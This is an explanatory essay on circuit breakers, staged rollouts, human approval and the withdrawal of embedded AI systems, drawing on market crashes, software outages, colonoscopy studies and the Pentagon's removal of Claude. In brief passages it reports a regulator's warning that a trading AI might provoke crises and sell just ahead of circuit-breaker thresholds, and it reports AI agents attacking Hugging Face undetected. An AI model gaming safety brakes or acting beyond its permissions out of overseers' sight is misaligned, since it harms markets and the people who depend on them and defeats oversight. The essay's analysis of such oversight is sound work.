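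People mistakenly treated a high volume of trading as a sign that buyers were plentiful. High-frequency traders, firms whose computers buy and sell within fractions of a second, bought many of the contracts and then traded them back and forth with one another. In 14 seconds they traded more than 27,000 contracts but added only about 200 to their holdings. Suppose 20,000 contracts change hands in one minute and the program sells 1,800 in the next. If the traders then pass the same contracts around until the volume reaches 60,000 in a minute, the program sells 5,400, although no new buyer has appeared.

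The fall reached the stock market almost immediately, because other firms were buying the cheap futures and selling the matching shares. By 2:45:28, less than 1% of the morning's buy orders for the E-Mini were left.

At that moment the Chicago Mercantile Exchange's system automatically stopped E-Mini trading for five seconds. Buyers came back during the pause, and the price began to rise soon after trading resumed. The fund's program kept selling. It had sold about 35,000 contracts before the halt, and it sold the other 40,000 as prices rose. So the halt worked without anyone finding or fixing the fault, because it broke the loop in which falling prices drove buyers away and the loss of buyers pushed prices lower.

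Individual shares did worse, partly because of other brakes. Many trading firms had set their own systems to pause after a sudden price move, so that staff could check whether the data were wrong. Pausing was sensible for each firm, but these firms were normally the ones ready to buy, and sell orders kept arriving after they paused. Some shares traded for a penny and others for $100,000, because the only orders left were placeholders at prices nobody had expected to use. In 20 minutes, more than 20,000 trades took place at prices at least 60% away from where the shares had started, and the exchanges cancelled them all after the market closed.

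The exchange's halt stopped buyers and sellers together, whereas the firms' separate pauses mostly removed buyers. An embedded AI system that shuts itself off when its data look strange can cause the same kind of trouble as the firms' pauses. If a hospital's scheduling system stops, patients still arrive, and the neighbouring hospital's system then receives unusual data too.

Favorable circumstances may also have helped the five-second pause work. FOW's *US plan to prevent another Flash Crash* reports that the regulators' advisory committee thought the pause had worked well but might be too short if major news caused the next fall.

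### When one safeguard disabled another

After 2010, US regulators added price bands for individual shares. If a share stays at the edge of its band for 15 seconds, trading in it pauses for five minutes. They also revised the market-wide circuit breaker. It now halts all share trading for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 falls 7% in a day, and again if the fall reaches 13%. If the fall reaches 20%, trading ends for the day.

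On 24 August 2015, prices fell sharply as the market opened, and the bands produced 1,278 pauses. InvestmentNews' *SEC report revisits sting of unsolved Aug. 24 market slide* says that 1,058 of these were in 327 exchange-traded products, mostly funds that people can buy and sell like shares. Traders normally keep such a fund's price close to the value of the shares it holds by buying whichever is cheaper and selling the other. That morning many of the shares had no current price, because the New York Stock Exchange opens trading partly by hand on volatile days. Five minutes after the start, trading had begun in only 38% of its S&P 500 companies.

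Late openings don't explain everything. A fund that follows the Nasdaq-100 index also swung wildly, although its shares had all opened on time.

The market-wide breaker never tripped. According to the SEC's *Equity Market Volatility on August 24, 2015* (2015), the largest fund tracking the S&P 500 fell by as much as 7.8%, but the official index fell by only 5.2%. The index still used Friday's closing price for any share that had not yet opened on its main exchange. If, for example, the shares that have opened are down 8% and two fifths of the index by value has not opened, the index falls by only 4.8%.

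A careful opening procedure had therefore left the circuit breaker without the prices it needed. This may not have mattered much that day, since the fund was back above its opening price by 9:40. But a benefits office could easily make the same mistake, for example by setting its software to halt when the refusal rate passes a limit but calculating that rate from last month's cases.

### How expecting a halt can speed up a fall

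China's exchanges introduced a market-wide circuit breaker in early January 2016 and withdrew it after four trading days. The breaker halted trading for 15 minutes if the CSI 300, an index of large Chinese companies, fell 5%, and for the rest of the day if it fell 7%.

The first halt achieved little, as the times in Shine's *Circuit breaker suspended. Now what?* show. On 4 January it began at 1:12 p.m., and the market closed for the day at 1:33, about six minutes after trading resumed. On 7 January the first halt came 12 minutes after the opening, and trading ended for the day by about 10 a.m. In Reuters' *China Suspends Market Circuit Breaker After Stock Rout* (2016), a spokesman for the regulator denied that the breaker was the main reason for the slump but accepted that it had done more harm than good. Analysts thought the two thresholds were too low and too close together.

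Economists have since explained how a circuit breaker can make people sell sooner. *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers* (Chen, Petukhov and colleagues, 2024) starts from the fact that investors cannot respond to news during a halt. Shares therefore become riskier to hold as a halt gets closer, and some investors sell to avoid being locked in. The price then has to fall further to attract buyers, which brings the halt even closer. Traders call this the magnet effect.

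To test the model, Chen's group looked at E-Mini trades from 2013 to 2020. Volume and volatility rose as the market approached the threshold, and volatility rose faster the closer it got. This fits the model, but markets that have already fallen far tend to be volatile with or without a breaker, so it is hard to tell how much the breaker added. *Intraday price jumps, market liquidity, and the magnet effect of circuit breakers* found that in Chinese index futures, overall volatility stayed steady as a halt approached, but sudden price jumps became more likely.

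A tight circuit breaker can also start the run it was meant to prevent, because it limits how much investors can lose by selling early. *Circuit breakers and market runs* (Bongaerts, De Luca and Van Achter, 2024) models investors who may need cash now or later and who can sell early to get ahead of one another. Suppose a share is worth 100, and there is a 5% chance that a crisis tomorrow will force its owner to sell for 60. Waiting then loses the owner 2 on average (0.05 × 40). If selling today alongside other nervous owners would bring only about 90, the owner would lose 10, so it is better to wait. But if a breaker halts trading at 99, selling today loses at most 1, which is less than the expected loss from waiting, so every owner has a reason to try to sell today.

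The same tight breaker can be useful when a crisis is more likely. At a 30% chance, waiting costs 12, so owners rush to sell with or without a breaker, and a halt at 99 limits that pointless selling. But if many owners really need cash today, Bongaerts and his co-authors find that the breaker should be loose, because stopping those owners from selling does harm. A regulator would have to estimate these probabilities before choosing a threshold, and a regulator who gets them wrong may do worse than one with no breaker at all.

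Most embedded AI systems couldn't produce a magnet effect by themselves. Software that calculates benefits, for example, wouldn't speed up because a halt was near. The danger arises when people or AI agents compete for something that the halt would cut off. If a ministry announced that its automated grant program would stop after 10,000 applications, applicants would rush to apply, and the program would reach the limit sooner than if nobody had known about the limit.

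### What the halts of March 2020 achieved

The US market-wide circuit breaker tripped four times in ten days at the start of the Covid-19 pandemic, after tripping only once in the previous 32 years. Each of those four times, the S&P 500 had fallen 7%, and trading stopped for 15 minutes.

| Date | Halt began | Fall by the end of the day |
|---|---|---|
| 9 March | 9:34 a.m. | 7.6% |
| 12 March | 9:35 a.m. | 9.5% |
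| 16 March | 9:30 a.m., one second after the opening | 12% |
| 18 March | 12:56 p.m. | 5.2% |

On three of the four days, the market closed lower than when the halt began. A pause could help investors think about the pandemic but could not improve the news about it.

The *Report of the Market-Wide Circuit Breaker (“MWCB”) Working Group* (2021) nevertheless concluded that the halts appeared to calm the market without causing harm. More than 9,000 shares and funds stopped trading on time, and every S&P 500 company was trading again within 15 minutes of the end of each halt. After trading resumed, second-to-second volatility quickly fell to about the level of other turbulent days that spring.

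The group included the exchanges that run the circuit breaker, their industry regulator and advisers from large trading and investment firms, so it was partly evaluating its own work. It also couldn't observe what would have happened on those mornings without a halt. But it did report that futures trading in Chicago continued for about a minute after each halt, because staff there had to halt trading manually when they heard the news on a conference call. Traders exchanged about 4,400 contracts in those minutes.

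Other researchers disagree about whether investors sold faster because they saw a halt coming, which is known as the magnet effect. The World Federation of Exchanges, another industry body, reports in *New Research Finds Circuit Breakers Effective as Tools to Manage Volatility* that traders instead held back just before the halts. The MIT Golub Center for Finance and Policy thought that prices fell faster as they neared the threshold. *Do Market-Wide Circuit Breakers Calm the Markets or Panic Them?* found more volatility immediately after trading reopened, but also more buying of the shares that had fallen hardest.

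Hui Chen, who led the work on the magnet effect, doubts that the halts were necessary. He told Vereckey, in *The dark side of stock market circuit breakers*, that the data showed no obvious signs that the market was malfunctioning as prices neared the thresholds. He would set wider thresholds where prices normally move more, which China did not do, and have regulators look for direct evidence of disorder as well as falling prices.

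This advice fits the record well. In May 2010 there were plain signs of disorder, as buy orders had almost vanished and a few firms were passing the same contracts among themselves. A halt is most useful in cases like this, when prices have moved because buyers lack time. It is least useful when prices have moved because the world has changed, and in March 2020 investors were mostly reacting to real bad news.

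AI could make both problems harder. In April 2025 the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee warned that firms using similar AI models might take similar positions and then sell together in a crisis. It also said a trading system might learn that crises are profitable and act to make them more likely. Such a system might also learn the thresholds that trip circuit breakers and sell just before prices reach them. In October 2025 the Financial Stability Board, which brings together financial authorities from the largest economies, reported that most of these authorities were still at an early stage of monitoring how firms use AI. In January 2026 a committee of British MPs called for stress tests built around an AI-driven market shock, which would at least show whether existing breakers trip in time.

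### Releasing changes in stages

Software companies use a different brake, the staged rollout, in which they send a change to a small group first and widen the release only if nothing goes wrong. This limits how far a failure can spread before anyone knows about it, whereas a circuit breaker stops a failure that has already begun to spread.

A faulty update from the cybersecurity company CrowdStrike showed how far a failure can spread without a brake on speed. On 19 July 2024, the company sent customers a file describing new kinds of attack. The file made CrowdStrike's program look for a 21st piece of data when it had received only 20, and the error crashed Windows. CrowdStrike withdrew the file after 78 minutes, but by then it had disabled about 8.5 million computers. Morrow's *The global tech outage showed how we're just one mistake away* reports that airlines cancelled 5,000 flights that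 day and some emergency phone lines stopped working.

Withdrawing the faulty file quickly did little to help the machines that had already crashed, because many could not stay on long enough to receive the correction. Technicians had to restart those machines one at a time and delete the file by hand.

CrowdStrike was already cautious with new versions of its program and let customers delay installing them. But it sent files about new attacks to everyone at once, because a customer without the latest file is open to the latest attack. After the outage, it began releasing those files in stages too, added tests for them, and gave customers more control over when they arrived.

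Suppose a company has 8.5 million machines to update and sends the change to 0.1% of them at first, 1% after an hour, 10% after two hours and the rest after three. The damage then depends on how long the fault takes to show itself:

| Time until someone notices the fault | Machines with the faulty update by then |
|---|---|
| 10 minutes | 8,500 |
| 90 minutes | 85,000 |
| 2½ hours | 850,000 |
| One week | 8.5 million |

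CrowdStrike's fault belonged in the top row because a crashed computer is impossible to overlook. Releasing the update in stages an hour apart would have prevented 99.9% of the damage. The same stages would not have contained a fault that took a week to appear, and the defect in Microsoft's 2026 network fix stayed hidden for months. A company can lengthen the stages to catch slower faults, but customers then wait longer for changes they need.

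Cloudflare, whose network carries traffic for roughly a fifth of all websites, uses a machine-learning model to judge whether a visitor is a person or a bot. The model uses a file listing the features to consider, and Cloudflare sends a fresh copy to its whole network every few minutes to keep up with new bots. On 18 November 2025, a change to database permissions caused a query to return duplicate entries, which doubled the file's size. The file then exceeded a built-in limit of 200 features, and the software that read it crashed. Many websites were unreachable for about three hours.

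The limit was a safeguard meant to stop the software from using too much memory. It did harm because the software had no safe way to respond when a file exceeded it. If the software had rejected the new file and kept using the old one, visitors would probably have noticed nothing. Cloudflare restored service by manually switching back to the old file. It then promised to check its own files as strictly as it checks files from customers, and to build more switches for turning off a single feature everywhere.

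Less than three weeks later, on 5 December, Cloudflare sent a change to its entire network within seconds. The change was meant to protect customers from a newly discovered security flaw, but it broke about 28% of the web traffic Cloudflare handles. The outage lasted 25 minutes. Cloudflare then said it would release configuration changes gradually, as it already did with new software. Both CrowdStrike and Cloudflare had released software gradually but exempted the small data files that controlled it, although a bad file could do just as much damage.

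Much of what changes an embedded AI system's behaviour is not program code. A hospital may spend months testing a new model and then let anyone edit the instructions or reference documents that the model reads. If only the model goes through a staged rollout, a wrong drug dose in one of those documents can still reach every ward at once.

### Amazon's disputed friction

In March 2026, Amazon had to decide how much to slow its engineers' use of AI. Its shopping website had four serious failures in a week. In one of them, customers couldn't check out or see prices for six hours.

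Journalists and the company give different accounts of what followed. Roytburg (2026), in *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop*, relays reports by the Financial Times and CNBC about internal documents. One, prepared for a meeting about the failures, at first listed "GenAI-assisted changes" as a factor in incidents going back months, but someone removed the line before the meeting. Dave Treadwell, the executive in charge of the website's technology, reportedly wrote that safeguards for generative AI were not yet fully established. He said the company would add "controlled friction" to changes affecting the most critical parts of the shop. Rogelberg (2026), in *‘Proceed with caution’*, writes that the Financial Times also reported that junior and mid-level engineers would need a senior colleague's approval for changes they had made with AI.

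Amazon denied much of this. It said that AI-written code caused none of the incidents, that it had introduced no new approval requirements for engineers who use AI, and that only one of the incidents involved an AI tool. In that incident, an engineer followed wrong advice that the tool had drawn from an outdated internal wiki. Amazon added that its systems had let the engineer's mistake spread further than it should have.

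Nobody outside Amazon can determine how large a part AI played in the earlier incidents. By Amazon's account, the AI tool gave advice from a page that someone had failed to update, an engineer followed it, and nothing stopped the resulting failure from spreading. A rule about AI-written code would not have applied, because no such code was involved. Limits on how much of the shop a single change can affect would have helped, whether a person or an AI made the mistake.

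Amazon did add an approval step at its cloud-computing division, Amazon Web Services, after a dispute over whether an AI agent had caused an earlier outage there. The Stack reports that the division said it had made peer review mandatory for access to live systems. Amazon attributed that outage to human error too, and its choice of remedy suggests that it sees some value in approval.

### Human approval as a brake

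Requiring a person to approve each action slows a system to the speed at which people can read. If reviewers read carefully, this is the most flexible brake, because they can spot faults that nobody thought to set a threshold for. It is much less certain that they can keep reading carefully as volume rises.

Suppose engineers make 100 changes a day, 2% of them are faulty, and a reviewer catches 80% of the faults. About two faulty changes get through every five days. AI then raises the number of changes to 400 a day, and the same reviewer has a quarter of the time for each. If the reviewer now catches only 40% of the faults, 24 faulty changes get through in five days, 12 times as many as before, although the number of changes has only quadrupled. Even if AI also halved the share of changes that are faulty, 12 would still get through.

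The fall from 80% to 40% is an assumption, and good measurements of it are scarce. Tech Brew's *A vibe check for AI coding* describes companies that can produce far more software than they can easily review, which is evidence of strain but doesn't show how many faults reviewers miss. It also quotes the analyst Holger Mueller, who says AI code should be held to the human error rate. That standard is fair but doesn't account for volume. If AI code is as reliable as human code but there is four times as much of it, reviewers still have four times as many faults to find.

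Reviewers may also miss a larger share of errors as the system's errors become rarer. In a laboratory experiment published in 2005, the psychologist Jeremy Wolfe and his colleagues asked volunteers to look for tools in cluttered pictures. The volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half of the pictures contained one, but 30% when only one picture in 100 did. People search less carefully when they rarely find anything. These were quick visual searches, and an engineer with an hour and automated tests should do better. But someone who approves hundreds of recommendations a day, nearly all of them correct, is in much the same position as Wolfe's volunteers.

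AI can do some of the reviewing, and Anthropic released a tool for checking AI-written code in the week of Amazon's meeting. An AI reviewer can keep up with any volume of code, but it is less useful if a similar model wrote the code, because similar models tend to make the same mistakes.

Requiring approval for fewer changes is more promising. If 20 of the 400 daily changes affect payments, a reviewer with 400 minutes can spend 20 minutes on each of them instead of one minute on every change. This is roughly what "controlled friction" would mean if Amazon applied it only to the critical parts of its shop. But someone has to decide in advance which changes are dangerous, and Cloudflare would probably not have listed a change to database permissions.

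Some systems also act too fast for human approval. No person could have approved 27,000 trades in 14 seconds. The time for human judgement in May 2010 was before the sale began, when the fund company chose a program that ignored price. People can approve the limits within which a very fast system acts, but they need an automatic brake to enforce them.

### Failures that don't trip the brake

The brakes that worked responded to a clear signal, either falling prices or crashing computers, that an exchange or a company could detect within minutes. In *Systemic Risks of Interacting AI*, Darius, Hoppe and Aleksandrov (2025) distinguish sudden disasters, such as a blackout after a mistake in an AI-run power grid, from slow erosion, such as the growing political division that they attribute partly to social media algorithms. Circuit breakers and staged rollouts suit sudden disasters.

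A brake would have stopped some quiet failures. The voice software at ETS flagged 97% of the exam recordings as suspicious, so a rule that halted the process at 30% would have stopped it on the first day. A cap on weekly notices would also have caught Robodebt's surge in debt cases. Neither rule requires anyone to know which individual decisions are wrong. But a brake on an organisation's own software does little if the organisation sees the warning sign as success. The Australian department behind Robodebt wanted the higher numbers, and would probably have raised a cap that got in the way.

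A low, steady error rate is harder to catch. Suppose an office halts its software if more than 50 people a day complain, and the software wrongly refuses 20 people a day, all of whom complain. The brake never triggers, although 7,300 people a year lose money they were owed. The office could instead count complaints since the last full inspection and halt the software at 500, which this fault would reach in 25 days. That would catch slow faults as well as fast ones, though an occasional inspection would find nothing. It would still depend on people complaining, which many of Robodebt's victims were badly placed to do.

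Slow detection also weakens brakes against deliberate action by AI agents, because an automatic halt can't respond to something nobody is measuring. When OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, the activity went undetected for days.

Faults that spread thinly across many organisations may not trigger any brake. If 100 lenders use similar models and each wrongly refuses 20 good applicants a month, no single lender has much reason to stop, but together they refuse 2,000. Stock exchanges have an index that combines the share prices of large companies and is updated every second, but lending, hiring and benefits have nothing comparable. A regulator could build one from lenders' records, though such a measure can go wrong on the day it is most needed, as happened in August 2015.

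Even a well-informed regulator might hesitate to use a brake. Investors lose little if they have to wait 15 minutes to sell a share, but a halt to all automated lending could leave buyers unable to complete a home purchase, and a week without benefit payments could leave people unable to pay rent. Officials who know this will tend to set the thresholds high, or override the brake when it trips, unless the work can continue another way while the system is off.

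## Can an AI system be withdrawn once people depend on it?

An organisation can realistically halt an AI system only if its work can carry on some other way. Much of the dispute over early adoption also depends on whether people can go back. In Gans's example, a society that can undo its adoption should use AI fully even at a 39% chance of harm, but one that can't should do so only if the chance is below about 15%. Two people who agree about how dangerous AI is can therefore disagree about how fast to adopt it if only one of them expects to be able to undo it.

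### What going back requires

Switching off software usually takes minutes. Returning to another way of working takes much more, and each requirement gets harder to meet the longer people use the system:

| Requirement | How it weakens with time |
|---|---|
| A technical way to switch the system off | Other programs start to use its output, so they stop when it stops |
| Staff with the necessary skills | People get out of practice, then retire, and nobody trains replacements |
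| Another supplier or method | Employees build their routines around one product, and the old forms and software disappear |
| Legal power to withdraw it | Contracts renew, suppliers go to court, and new laws exempt systems already in use |
| Willingness to bear the cost | Budgets shrink to match the savings, and rivals that keep the system gain an advantage |

Withdrawing an AI system takes as long as the slowest requirement for doing so. If a benefits office can switch off its software in a minute and find another supplier in three months, but needs two years to train caseworkers, going back to caseworkers takes two years. The requirements also affect one another. As caseworkers leave, going back becomes more expensive, so managers see less reason to prepare for it.

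Skilled staff can disappear without anyone deciding to get rid of them. RAND's *Preparedness for the AI Era Requires a Reserve of Critical Workers* (2026) cites AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, who said in 2016 that people should stop training radiologists because AI would soon replace them. If a country had taken this advice and 5% of its radiologists had retired each year, it would now have about 60% as many as in 2016.

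RAND gives the example of COBOL, an old programming language that many US states still relied on to pay unemployment benefits when 24 million people lost their jobs at the start of the Covid-19 pandemic. So few programmers knew COBOL that states had to call some out of retirement. That worked because the retired programmers could still do the job, which becomes less likely with every year that nobody learns the language.

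### Colonoscopy with the AI switched off

Skills may also fade in people who stay in their jobs. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, found direct evidence of this in only one study, which Budzyń and colleagues published in 2025. They examined four Polish centres that had introduced AI for colonoscopy, a camera examination of the bowel. The software marks possible growths on the video while the doctor looks for them.

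Budzyń's group compared only examinations that doctors did without the AI, in the three months before it was introduced and the three months after. The 19 doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of 795 examinations before the AI was introduced and 22.4% of 648 afterwards. That is six fewer patients in every hundred, though the true drop could plausibly be anywhere from about two to ten.

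The study was observational, so something other than the AI may have caused the fall in the detection rate. In Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to observational study looking at detection rate of precancerous growths*, Venet Osmani points out that the total number of colonoscopies, with and without AI, rose from 795 to 1,382, so the doctors may have been rushed or tired. Osmani also doubts that someone with decades of experience could lose a skill in three months, and suggests the doctors may only have changed their habits.

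Even with the AI switched on, doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of examinations, down from 28.4% before they had it, according to Healthcare in Europe. Either something else had changed, such as the workload or the mix of patients, or the doctors relied on the AI so heavily that they did worse even with its help. Yuichi Mori, who co-wrote the study, suggested that earlier trials may have overstated the benefit of AI because the doctors working without it in those trials had already lost some skill by using it the rest of the time.

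Mori also worked on a separate Norwegian trial, which ran from 2021 to 2025. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) covers 5,013 colonoscopies that 13 doctors performed before they had AI, while they used it, and after they stopped using it. The researchers counted examinations that found at least one polyp of 5 mm or more, which is a rougher measure than counting those that found adenomas because it relies on the doctor's own estimate of size.

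| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

AI helped the less experienced doctors while they had it. After adjusting for differences between patients, Pedersen and colleagues found no clear change in either group between the first phase and the last. Six doctors did worse in the last phase than in the first, five did better and two stayed about the same.

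The Polish doctors were still using AI for other patients when the researchers measured their unaided work, whereas the Norwegians had stopped using it. Pedersen and colleagues think the loss of skill may therefore be temporary. If they are right, the Polish result is the better guide to what would happen in a sudden outage, and the Norwegian result is the better guide to a permanent withdrawal.

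I wouldn't rely much on the second half of that yet. For the experienced doctors, the margin of error in the Norwegian study allows for a fall from 28.3% to about 23%, nearly as large as the Polish one. Three of the less experienced doctors did 25 or fewer examinations in the last phase, and that whole group was still learning, which could hide a loss of skill. The doctors in both studies had also worked without AI first, so neither study included people who trained with it from the first day and have no earlier skill to recover.

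A hospital could easily miss the change. *The Safety Failures We Are Not Instrumenting* (Kasneci and Kasneci, 2026) argues that organisations can keep human oversight on paper while losing the ability to question what a system recommends. The paper offers this as a way of looking at the problem and doesn't estimate how common it is. The colonoscopy studies make it plausible, because the fall in Poland could be seen only by counting the unaided examinations separately.

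### Two quick withdrawals

On 31 March 2023, Italy's data-protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' personal data. OpenAI blocked ChatGPT throughout Italy and restored it on 28 April, after adding privacy notices and age checks. ChatGPT had been public for only four months when it was blocked, so hardly any organisation could have come to depend on it.

*Beyond Code* (2025) estimates that Italian programmers' productivity fell 8.7% in the first week, compared with programmers in countries that kept access. That average includes people who had never used ChatGPT. If only a third of the programmers had been using it and the rest were unaffected, the users' productivity would have fallen by about 26%.

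Programmers' output recovered fairly quickly after Italy banned ChatGPT, according to *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (2023), but partly because people got round the ban. Italians' searches for VPNs, which can make a user appear to be in another country, jumped on the first working day and died down over the next three, probably because people looked for a way back to ChatGPT and found one. So the recovery is poor evidence that programmers could do without the tool.

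*The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (2024) found that Italy's 2023 ban on ChatGPT slowed experienced programmers on routine tasks but briefly raised beginners' output, which suggests that ChatGPT wasn't helping everyone at the time. The paper also notes that many companies forbid VPNs on their own devices, so people probably evaded the ban mostly on private ones. A clerk can reach a blocked chatbot from a phone, but a benefits office can't get its award software back that way. Withdrawing an embedded AI system is therefore easier to enforce than a chatbot ban, but it does far more damage to the work.

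The withdrawal of Cruise's driverless taxis was more complete. On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian, throwing her into the path of a Cruise car, which struck her, stopped, and then dragged her about 20 feet as it tried to pull over. California's motor-vehicle department suspended Cruise's permits on 24 October, partly on the grounds that the company had misrepresented the safety of its technology. Two days later Cruise stopped driverless operations across the United States. In November it recalled all 950 of its cars to correct their software, and at the end of 2024 its owner, General Motors, stopped funding the taxi service.

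Nearly everything needed to withdraw Cruise's driverless taxis was in place. One company controlled all the cars, and the state had a permit it could suspend. Passengers could take a bus or an ordinary taxi, since people still had the skill to drive. Most of the financial loss fell on General Motors, so few voters had a reason to object. None of this would hold for a city that had relied on driverless taxis for 20 years, cut its bus routes and raised a generation without driving licences. The Cruise case shows that a regulator can withdraw an AI system within days of deciding to if hardly anyone depends on it.

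### Seven months to replace one model

The US Defense Department has tried to withdraw an AI system that its staff depended on. Anthropic's Claude was the only AI model on the department's classified networks. After Anthropic refused to lift its restrictions on mass surveillance of Americans and on fully autonomous weapons, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave the department six months, starting on 27 February 2026, to stop using Claude. A written order in March allowed exemptions only for critical work with "no viable alternative", according to CBS News' *Internal Pentagon memo orders military commanders to remove Anthropic AI technology*.

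The department was better placed than most organisations to stop using Anthropic's tools. It had money, authority over its own staff, and several rival suppliers eager to replace Anthropic, although the company challenged the decision in court. It still finished more than a month late. *Pentagon stops using Anthropic AI tools after blacklisting company, BBC told*, a BBC report republished by MyJoyOnline, quotes the department's statement of 5 October that it had stopped. Several people told the BBC that staff had been using Claude only the week before, including in operations against Iran.

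Much of the delay came from what people had built around the model. Military Times' *Hegseth wants Pentagon to dump Claude* (2026) reports that Maven, an intelligence and targeting platform run by Palantir, contained prompts and automated tasks made with Anthropic's coding tool. Palantir had to choose another model and rebuild parts of its software. The head of one contractor thought certifying a replacement system could take 12 to 18 months. Some staff went back to searching large datasets by hand in Excel. Others deliberately delayed the switch because they liked Claude or expected the dispute to end.

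Emil Michael, the department's technology chief, described a smoother change. He said in September that about 90% of the work had moved, and that Maven had moved months earlier (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). But the BBC's sources still described Claude as embedded in Maven. By either account, the department took about seven months, well under the contractor's estimate.

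This withdrawal was harder because Claude hadn't failed and users thought it was the best tool available, and because the war with Iran began the day after Hegseth's announcement. But it was easier than a true reversal, because the department mostly replaced one AI model with similar ones. The case is therefore good evidence about changing suppliers but weak evidence about working without AI.

Michael called it a mistake to have relied on a single model, whoever made it. Using several would make it easier to drop one, but wouldn't help much against a fault they all shared. Managers with three interchangeable models may also feel safe enough to lay off the last people who could do the work themselves.

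### When other systems rest on it

Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky (2026) argue in *Load-Bearing*, a study for the Carnegie Endowment, that AI is becoming essential to running US power grids, transport and communications faster than anyone is making it safe to rely on. As AI displaces workers, fewer people remain who could step in during a failure or return to the old way of working. They expect reversing course to become difficult and "prohibitively costly".

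They draw a comparison with the 1990s, when utilities began connecting their control systems to the internet. Utilities have struggled with the resulting cyberattacks ever since. A bank's faulty model may send an unnecessary fraud alert, but a faulty control system at a utility can cut off power or water.

Pendleton and colleagues recommend applying proven methods for adopting risky technology before AI becomes too deeply built in, partly because companies are now spending so much on AI that making it resilient would add little to the cost. Adding the same protection to a finished system would mean taking it apart. The internet comparison supports this point about timing well, but it is weaker support for the claim that reversal will become impossible, since few utilities ever tried to disconnect.

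AI also depends on other sectors for electricity, water and telecommunications. Suppose a grid operator uses AI in a distant data centre to decide which power stations to start after a blackout. If the blackout has also cut off the data centre, the operator has to restart the grid without the AI.

AI may also be least reliable during a crisis. In *Resilience Meets Autonomy*, Sharma and Pursiainen (2026) argue that systems trained on ordinary conditions struggle with cascading failures that go beyond anything in their training. They propose limiting what AI may do by itself in infrastructure, with four levels of human oversight depending on how complex the task is and how bad a failure would be. This would also help keep it possible to withdraw the AI, because people who regularly make some of the decisions stay in practice. But they need to practice on unusual days too, because that is when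 they would have to take over.

### A hospital's week without its AI

Suppose a hospital's AI drafts reports on 600 scans a day, and five radiologists check them. Each check takes four minutes, so the five can check all 600 in an eight-hour day. When the AI stops, each scan takes ten minutes and they can read only 240. The backlog grows by 360 scans a day and reaches 2,520 after a week.

The backlog doesn't shrink when the AI comes back, because five radiologists can only just keep up with new scans. A sixth radiologist, checking 120 scans a day, would need three weeks to clear it.

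If 200 of the daily scans are urgent, the five can still read all of those on time, but only if someone can pick them out. A hospital that let the AI do the sorting has lost that as well. To get through the week without serious harm, it must already have:

- a way to open scans and patient records that doesn't go through the AI's software, and a rule for sorting urgent scans by hand
- a named person on each shift who may switch the system off
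- radiologists who have recently read scans unaided
- extra radiologists on call, or an agreement with a hospital that uses a different product
- a log of the AI's recent reports, in case a fault caused the shutdown
- a test that the system must pass before anyone switches it back on

The log could matter more than the rest, because without it the hospital might not know which patients to call back. If the AI had been wrong for three days before anyone noticed, the hospital would have another 1,800 scans to reread, which would take all five radiologists seven and a half days.

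The Payne Institute's *Managing the AI Future* recommends that when public bodies buy a system, the contract require a decision log, a named person who can pause or reverse decisions, and a plan for working when data or connections fail. A supplier has much more reason to agree to such terms before the sale than after it.

A week without AI would be harder for an electricity operator than for a hospital in one respect, because a hospital can let routine scans wait, while supply and demand on a grid have to match from one second to the next. If AI forecasts demand, the operator needs an older forecasting method ready to use at once, and should probably run more spare power stations that week because the forecasts will be worse. If the operator has closed those stations because good forecasts made them unnecessary, recovering the old method won't be enough.

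### What a fallback costs and saves

Parametrix, which insures companies against cloud outages, estimated that the faulty CrowdStrike update of 2024 directly cost the 500 largest US companies, excluding Microsoft, $5.4 billion. Delta Air Lines put its own loss at about $500 million over five days. Neither figure measures how much a fallback would have saved, since even a well-prepared airline would have cancelled some flights.

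Good figures for the cost of fallbacks are harder to find, so I use the hospital example again. Suppose the hospital keeps three extra radiologists for a total of $1.5 million a year, and in normal times they do work worth $1 million, such as rereading a sample of the AI's reports. The reserve then costs $500,000 a year. In a week without AI, the three would read 1,008 scans that would otherwise have waited. If such a week comes once in ten years, the hospital pays $5 million to prevent 1,008 delays, or about $5,000 each. That price is worth paying to avoid a delay in scanning a tumour, but not a sore knee.

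Ten hospitals could share the three radiologists, but this helps much less if they all use the same product. If each hospital has its bad week at a different time, the radiologists are needed about one week a year, and the price falls to about $500 a delay. But if the product fails everywhere at once, the three can still read only 1,008 scans that week, and the price returns to $5,000.

RAND doubts that markets will pay for enough of this, because a reserve looks wasteful until it is needed. It wants governments to organise reserves of critical workers, with paid training places, incentives for experienced staff to stay, and regular drills. That seems right where the public would bear most of the harm, as with electricity. A firm whose failure would mostly hurt itself already has a reason to pay for its own fallback.

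How much an organisation should spend on resilience also depends on how widespread serious AI failures become. RAND expects resilience mainly to protect profits and market position if these failures stay rare and local, but some organisations' survival could depend on it if failures start to spread through infrastructure and supply chains. Organisations can buy the cheapest protections, such as a log and a named person with the authority to stop the system, before they know which will happen.

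### Finding out before an emergency

The most direct test is to switch the system off. A hospital that manages without it for two hours on a quiet Sunday learns very little about whether it could manage for a week. A useful drill therefore lasts long enough for a backlog to form, includes an ordinary night shift, and doesn't give managers time to bring in their best people. Inspectors could then record how long staff took to switch to working without the system, how much urgent work they finished on time, how many mistakes they made, and how long the backlog lasted.

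Drills can do some harm, because patients go without a system that may be better than the doctor alone. In the Norwegian study, less experienced doctors found polyps in 7.6 more patients per hundred with AI than before they had it. If they did one colonoscopy in 20 without AI to stay in practice, they would, by a rough estimate, miss polyps in four more patients per 1,000 examinations. Experienced doctors gained nothing measurable from the AI, so their patients would lose almost nothing. Choosing the unaided cases at random would also let the hospital track its doctors' skill without the doubts about workload that affect the Polish study.

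Regulators need information from many organisations at once, but there is little information about where British infrastructure uses AI or how much operators depend on it. RAND's *AI monitoring and threat modelling in the UK’s critical national infrastructure* describes a project with the UK's AI Security Institute to develop indicators to help fill this gap, beginning with energy and water. The indicators cover how exposed operators are to AI, what makes them fragile, and how well prepared they are to recover.

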